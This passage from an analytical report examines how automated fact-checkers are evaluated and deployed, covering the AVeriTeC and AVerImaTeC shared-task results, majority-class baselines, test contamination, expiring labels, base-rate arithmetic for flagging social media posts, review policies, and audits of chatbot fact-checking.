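Since most readers will see only the text, the main limits of a check belong there and not behind a link. One-word labels leave no room for them. Full Fact and some other organisations write their verdicts as a sentence or more. One fact-checker told Warren and colleagues that loaded verbs can slip into such verdicts, which is a reason to keep the wording plain. A verdict on the mayor's claim could read:

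> The city spent 12.0 million on flood defences in 2025, the highest figure in cash terms in its published accounts, which begin in 1990. Adjusted for inflation, spending was higher in 2008, at 14.8 million in 2025 prices. We have not examined the ledgers for 1950 to 1989, which exist only on paper.

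## Testing a system and deciding what it may do alone

Developers test an automated fact-checker by running it on claims whose verdicts they already know and counting the matches. The score holds for those claims, with that evidence, at that time. Anyone who wants the system to label social media posts on its own needs to know how well it would do on a very different stream of posts, most of which are not false and some of which are only minutes old.

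### What a high score can hide

A system can score well just by guessing the most common verdict. In the 2025 test set of AVeriTeC, 71.9% of the 1,000 claims are refuted, 22.2% are supported, 4.2% lack enough evidence and 1.7% have conflicting evidence (Akhtar, Aly and colleagues, 2025, *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*). A program that always answered "refuted" would be 71.9% accurate. Its balanced accuracy, which is its average accuracy across the four verdicts, would be only 25%. Its macro-F1 would be 0.21, because its F1 score would be 0.84 for "refuted" and zero for the other three verdicts.

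An accuracy figure therefore means little unless it is compared with the score from always giving the same answer. *Team HUMANE at AVeriTeC 2025* (Yoon, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of 69.2% for its verdict model on AVeriTeC's development set. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 61.0%, about eight points lower.

A model may also have seen the test claims, or published checks of them, during its training. In the experiment by Usmanova and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 81% on AVeriTeC claims without any evidence, probably partly from memory. Organisers try to prevent this by collecting newer claims, but new models are soon trained on data from the same period. The 2025 test claims all date from 2024, and Qwen3, the model that teams used most often, probably finished its training around March 2025. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (Ullrich and Drchal, 2025), the paper on the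 winning system, lists this as one possible reason for the system's success.

Leaked evidence is easier to keep out, and the AVeriTeC organisers admit only pages that were online before the claim. But they also helped the systems by building each claim's evidence store partly from searches that used the annotators' own questions and answers, and by adding the annotators' source pages. On a sample of 20 claims, searching with the claim alone found complete evidence for 6, while the organisers' full set of searches found it for 19. A system checking a new claim would not have those searches.

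### The 2025 AVeriTeC results

The organisers wanted systems that a small newsroom could afford and that other researchers could rerun. They required each system to run on a single graphics card with 23 gigabytes of memory, use only models that anyone can download, and take at most one minute per claim on average. Systems could not call outside services, including search engines. Yoon and colleagues say these rules excluded models with more than ten billion parameters, but Akhtar and colleagues give no such limit. The winning model had 14 billion parameters, and Yoon's team compressed a 32-billion-parameter model to fit on the card.

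A verdict counted only if the system had also found good enough evidence:

1. A language model split the annotators' evidence for a claim into single facts.
2. It worked out what share of those facts the system's evidence covered, looking at no more than ten pieces.
3. If the share was above one half, the system got a point for the right verdict. Otherwise it got nothing, whatever its verdict.

Suppose the annotators' evidence on the mayor's claim contains four facts: the 2025 spending, the 2008 spending, the 2008 figure in 2025 prices, and the year the published accounts begin. A system that finds only the first two covers half of the facts, so it gets no point even if its verdict is right.

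Seven teams submitted systems that the organisers could run, and six beat the organisers' baseline score of 0.20. The table gives each team's overall score, average time per claim, and score on the claims with each verdict.

| Team | Score | Seconds per claim | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTU AIC | 0.33 | 54 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
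| HUMANE | 0.27 | 29 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yellow Flash | 0.25 | 32 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| FZIGOT | 0.24 | 19 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| EFC | 0.20 | 7 | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Checkmate | 0.20 | 23 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| OldJoe | 0.15 | 49 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

No system scored above 0.1 on claims that lacked enough evidence or had conflicting evidence. Some teams left out those two verdicts. That was sensible in a competition whose test contained only about 42 claims of one kind and 17 of the other, but it would be a bad way to build a fact-checker. People also rated a sample of the evidence that the systems retrieved. When the raters thought there was too little evidence for a verdict, the system had still answered "supported" or "refuted" about 70% of the time.

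All seven systems were also weak on claims about numbers, averaging 0.16 compared with 0.30 on claims about events. The mayor's claim would probably have been hard for them.

The winning system was not necessarily wrong about two-thirds of the claims, because it could get nothing for a right verdict based on good evidence that the annotators hadn't used. Akhtar and colleagues describe one case in which a human rater gave a system's evidence the top mark but the automatic score was low, because the wording and length differed from the annotators'. In another case, the evidence contradicted the annotators' figures but scored well because it was worded similarly. Across the sample, the automatic scores correlated with the human ratings at about 0.4 for coverage of the annotators' evidence and 0.24 for the relevance of the system's evidence.

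The scoring method also affected the ranking. The previous year's method compared the words of the two sets of evidence. Ullrich and Drchal list the scores that seven of the eight systems, including the baseline, would have received under it. Of these seven, the baseline would have come first with 0.50 and the actual winner fifth with 0.41.

### Claims with pictures

The 2026 task used posts that combine text and images. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that all six teams beat the baseline's 0.11 on 352 test claims, and that the winner scored 0.55. This doesn't show progress from 0.33, because the claims were different, teams could use commercial models such as Gemini and GPT-5.1, and a verdict counted if the evidence score was above 0.3 instead of 0.5.

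The systems did no better on uncertain claims. The winning system correctly labeled none of the roughly 21 claims that lacked enough evidence and two of the seven with conflicting evidence. The baseline was the weakest system overall but had the best score on claims without enough evidence, 0.19.

Cao and colleagues checked whether the winning system relied on memory by separately scoring the claims from after January 2025, the training cutoff of its model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it did, it should have done worse on these claims. It scored 0.73 on them and 0.53 on the older ones, which they think is because evidence about recent events is easier to find. But there were only 22 recent claims, so the system's true score on such claims could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9. The test is too small to show that memory played no part in the older results.

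The automatic scoring of evidence is also less trustworthy here. When two people rated the coverage of the same evidence, their ratings had a moderate correlation of 0.50. The automatic score's correlation with people's ratings was lower, at 0.31, and only 0.06 for the winning team's evidence. That team submitted only text, while the annotators' evidence sometimes included pictures. People often thought the text was enough, but the automatic score penalised the missing pictures.

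### Labels that expire

A verdict that was correct when an annotator recorded it can be wrong by the time someone uses it to test a system. If a test set from early 2026 labels "12.0 million is the most the city has ever spent on flood defences in a year" as supported, and the city then spends 13 million in 2026, a system that correctly answers "refuted" in 2027 will be marked wrong.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, built a Japanese benchmark to address this and two related problems. They collected answers from eleven language models to 85 questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, such as whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free. They split the answers into 1,913 claims, and three professional annotators judged each one. The answers to 46% of the questions could change over time.

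They fixed three things that most test sets leave vague:

- Each label has a reference time, usually the date on which the researchers collected the evidence. A system can receive that date along with the claim.
- Each label records how much the claim matters to the question. Only a quarter of the claims answer the question directly, and most of the rest add background.
- Only pages from a fixed list of 1,397 websites count as evidence. The list includes government bodies, universities, newspapers and companies. It leaves out two fact-checking sites, whose articles could give the verdict away.

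The researchers then gave six models the same 1,738 claims with different amounts of help. The table shows macro-F1 when the model received the claim without its date. Random guessing would score about 0.31.

| Model | No evidence | The deciding passage | A long extract around that passage | Extracts from up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Swallow | 0.44 | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3 Swallow | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
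| LLM-jp-4 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral Nemo Ja | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

The six models perform almost equally well when given the deciding passage, with a gap of 0.08 between the best and the worst. The gap grows to 0.25 when they have to pick the right source from several pages. A developer who tested only with the deciding passage could choose a much weaker model without noticing.

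Adding the original question and the whole answer that the claim came from made a larger difference. The four smaller models mostly stopped distinguishing supported claims from unsupported ones. LLM-jp-4 rated 93% of claims as supported, up from 54%, even when it was given the passage that settled the claim. It seems to have treated the answer as evidence for the claims taken from it. Performance fell much less for GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5.

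Adding the reference date changed scores by up to 0.06, but the change was larger than chance for only three models. All six models were less accurate on the central claims, those that answered the question directly, than on background claims. Sonnet 5 got 77% of the background claims right and 67% of the central ones, a difference that its overall accuracy of 75% does not show.

The benchmark's label "not enough information" means that the listed sites did not settle the claim, so a true claim supported only by a personal blog or a PDF would count as unsettled. The claims come from chatbots, which make different mistakes from politicians. Checking each claim cost about $7.50, so rechecking the whole set would cost roughly $14,000. Niwa and colleagues accept that this will have to be done regularly as the labels go out of date.

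### Finding where a wrong verdict came from

A developer cannot tell from a single score what to repair. When Pavlíček and colleagues compared small and full evidence stores, they saved everything the judge read and wrote, so they could trace each wrong verdict to the step that caused it. They used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC. One model with 9 billion parameters did all the judging in the main comparison.

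With the small stores, which held only the annotators' evidence, one search gave the judge the complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. The system still answered "not enough evidence" on 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted, and in 33 of those cases the judge had all the evidence.

The judge reached no verdict in 15 of the 33 cases. One claim called *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* a horror film, and the evidence described it as science fiction. The annotators marked the claim as refuted, but the judge did not, because the evidence did not rule out horror. The judge has a good case, since a film can belong to two genres, just as the singer in FEVER's "Shakira is Canadian" example can hold two citizenships. In four AVeriTeC cases, the evidence traced the claim to a satirical or fake news site, and the judge's explanation was that this did not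 show what had really happened.

In the other 18 cases the judge reached a verdict, but the program replaced it with "not enough evidence" because it failed certain checks. One FEVER claim said that Labor Day is incapable of honouring what workers have contributed to the country. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours exactly that. The judge reasoned correctly that the claim was refuted and marked the sentence as evidence against it, but then entered "supported" as the verdict. The program found no evidence for that verdict and changed it to "not enough evidence".

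The same slip happened in five of the 18 cases. If the program had taken the verdict from the judge's marks on the passages, it would have been right in all five. The researchers also gave the same evidence to ten judges, and eight of them sometimes wrote a verdict that contradicted their own reading of the passages.

Another check did more harm. When a claim contained a word such as "said" or "declared", a second call to the model had to confirm who had said what and when. This check blocked ten verdicts, seven of which were right. It ran on a claim that 35% of Nigeria's revenue "goes to states" because the program mistook "states" for a verb. On AVeriTeC, all the checks together lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%. Always answering "refuted" would have scored 66% on that sample, but its balanced accuracy would have been 25%, compared with the system's 58%.

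Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points with the full stores, and the distribution of errors changed. The table sorts the wrong verdicts on claims that had evidence.

| What happened to the annotators' evidence | Errors with small stores | Errors with full stores |
|---|---|---|
| It was not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| It was in the store, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| The search found it, but the system cut it before judging | 2 | 3 |
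| The judge had all of it | 56 | 20 |
| The run failed for a technical reason | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

The counts for the full AVeriTeC stores are rough because they record whether the system reached the right web page, not whether it read the right paragraph. Other pages may also have been good enough.

On the Wikipedia claims, almost all of the fall came from claims labelled "not enough information". The system matched that label on 49 of the 65 with the small stores and 14 with the full ones. A small store often contained nothing on the subject, so abstaining was easy. With all of Wikipedia to search, the system found related pages and gave a definite verdict. Nobody checked whether some of those verdicts were correct and the labels wrong.

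Pavlíček and colleagues also ran the simplest version of the system twice on the full stores. The judge received the same text for 292 of the 293 claims, yet its verdict changed on 32. On the FEVER 2.0 claims, accuracy was 57.0% in one run and 51.6% in the other. A gap of five points between two systems on a test of about 100 claims may therefore be only variation between runs.

The study has several other limits. The researchers had used the 293 claims while building the system, which could have raised its scores, but it did about as well on 714 Wikipedia claims not used in development. An AI model, Claude, proposed the finer categories of abstention, and no person independently checked them, though the split between 15 and 18 comes directly from the saved records. Only one small model ran the searches, so a stronger one might do better at each step. The method would still work on a stronger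 system, and it takes little extra work because a developer only has to save what the system already produces.

### One false post in a hundred

Even an accurate score from a test set is a poor guide to how a system will do on social media, because false claims are much rarer there. Suppose a platform runs a system on 1,000,000 posts, 1% of which are false. If the system catches 90% of the false posts and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will flag 9,000 false posts and 49,500 others, so about 85% of its flags will be wrong.

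| | False posts | Other posts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 49,500 | 58,500 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 940,500 | 941,500 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 58,500 flags, 9,000 are right, or about 15%. There are 99 other posts for every false one, so even a small error rate on those other posts produces most of the flags.

The same system would look excellent on the 2025 AVeriTeC test set, but only because the claims are different. It would flag 647 of the 719 refuted claims and 14 of the other 281, so 98% of its flags would be right.

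The 1% is only an illustration. Nobody knows the true share of false posts, and it varies with what counts as a claim. If 10% of posts were false, 67% of the flags would be right. If people sent the system only posts they already found suspicious, and 30% of those were false, 89% of the flags would be right. Choosing which posts to check can therefore improve the results as much as improving the system.

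A developer could also try to reduce the wrong flags. For nine flags in ten to be right at a base rate of 1%, the system would have to flag only about 0.1% of the posts that aren't false, a fiftieth of the rate in the example. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.1%, the developer would need to test the system on about 3,000 such posts without a single wrong flag. By comparison, the 2025 AVeriTeC test set has 222 supported claims.

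Cross-checking with a second system helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the second system had the same error rates but made its mistakes independently, the two would agree on 8,100 right flags and 2,475 wrong ones, so 77% of their shared flags would be right. If it repeated 60% of the first system's wrong flags, only 21% would be right. Models from different companies often make the same errors, so the true figure may be closer to 21%.

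### Publishing, drafting or triage

Whether 15% is good enough depends on what the system does with a flag. It might publish a "false" label by itself, draft a fact-check for a person to approve, or only triage the posts, sorting them so that people look first at the ones that matter most.

These invented numbers show how the comparison works. Suppose having a person review one flag counts as a loss of 1 unit, leaving a false post unlabelled counts as 10 on average, and labelling a post "false" when it isn't counts as 20. Suppose also that the most widely shared 5% of flagged posts account for 60% of the harm from unlabelled false posts.

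| Policy | Wrong labels published | Flagged false posts left unlabelled | Reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish every flag automatically | 49,500 | 0 | 0 | 990,000 |
| Publish nothing | 0 | 9,000 | 0 | 90,000 |
| Draft a check for every flag, with a person's approval | 0 | 0 | 58,500 | 58,500 |
| Triage, with a person reviewing the most widely shared 5% | 0 | 8,550 | 2,925 | 38,925 |

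Automatic publishing does eleven times as much harm as publishing nothing. It would be better only if a wrong label did less than about a fifth as much harm as an unlabelled false post. With a better system that wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the other posts, the harm from automatic publishing would fall from 990,000 to about 20,000.

Reviewing every draft has a low total cost in the table, but at ten minutes each the reviews would take 9,750 hours, more than five people's work for a year. The table's figures also depend on reviewers never making mistakes. If they approved one in ten of the wrong drafts, they would publish 4,950 wrong labels, and the total cost would rise to 157,500, more than the cost of doing nothing. Tired reviewers could easily do worse. In one experiment that Warren and colleagues reviewed, explanations made people more likely to follow a system when it was wrong. With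 triage, reviewers have a twentieth as many posts and can spend longer on each.

A newsroom can also choose different thresholds for different uses, as Arya and colleagues did with RealTiCheck. A wrong flag in a journalist's inbox wastes a few minutes of their time, but one on a public post can damage somebody's reputation. Caulfield predicts that fact-checkers will supervise a largely automated process. The system would then draft in batches, and its success would depend on how carefully the fact-checkers read each batch.

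The people who build these systems mostly advise against leaving them unsupervised. Akhtar and colleagues write that their data and models are not meant for fully automated content moderation, partly because a system trained on journalists' choices may copy their biases. Ullrich and Drchal intend their system to assist an informed user, not replace a fact-checker. Both papers describe small models from 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 would do much better. The base-rate argument still applies to these newer models, because it depends on the wrong-flag rate, which developers seldom measure on ordinary posts.

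### When the public asks a chatbot

Millions of people already use fact-checkers that publish automatically. When somebody tags Grok under a post on X, the answer appears in public without anyone reviewing it. *Hey chatbot, is this true?* (2025), an AFP report published in The Star, describes users turning to chatbots during that year's four-day conflict between India and Pakistan and finding more falsehoods, while platforms were cutting back on human fact-checkers. A Full Fact investigation covered by the *Northern Times* found that Google Lens gave misleading AI summaries of screenshots from videos that supposedly showed the wars in Ukraine and Gaza or the Air India crash of June 2025.

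Reports like these show that serious errors happen, but not how often. The same is true of Full Fact's 2026 test of five models, because the charity did not report how many questions it asked. Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark, and the first report from it is *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, also audits chatbots and publishes the results. According to The Decoder, the ten leading chatbots it tested repeated false claims in 18% of their answers in August 2024 and 35% a year later. Over that year, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero. *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) links both changes to web search and to updates that made the chatbots refuse less often.

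The doubling exaggerates the decline. If every response that neither refused nor repeated the false claim was good, then for every 100 questions, good answers rose by 14, from 51 to 65, and bad answers rose by 17. Among the questions the chatbots answered, the share of bad answers rose from 26% to 35%. Whether users were better off depends on how much more harm a bad answer does than a refusal. Because NewsGuard asks about claims it already knows to be false, its audits do not show how often chatbots call a true claim false, the mistake that matters most when false posts are rare.

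Renault and colleagues, who counted the 1.6 million fact-check requests on X, have the best evidence on Grok itself. In an early version of their study, from 2025, they compared Grok and Perplexity with professional fact-checkers on 100 posts. Grok agreed with the professionals about 55% of the time and Perplexity about 58%, while the professionals agreed with each other 64% of the time. The chatbots were therefore not far behind, although when professionals disagree with each other, they often differ only in how true or false they rate a claim. With 100 posts, the difference between Grok and Perplexity could easily be due to chance.

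X also has a system that keeps people in charge of publication. Volunteers write Community Notes, short corrections that can appear under a post. A note appears only if enough other volunteers rate it helpful, including some who have usually disagreed with each other in past ratings. In 2025 X began letting AI programs write notes under the same rule. A 2024 experiment by De and colleagues suggests that AI drafts can be good. A language model merged several volunteers' notes on a post into one, and people preferred the merged note to the best of the originals about three-quarters of the time.

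The rule guards against notes that please only one political side. It protects less well against a fluent note with a wrong figure in it, because most raters will not look the figure up. Each note also has to wait for ratings, while a false post may spread most in its first hours. AI programs can write far more notes than volunteers can rate, so X would still need a way to decide which drafts people see first.
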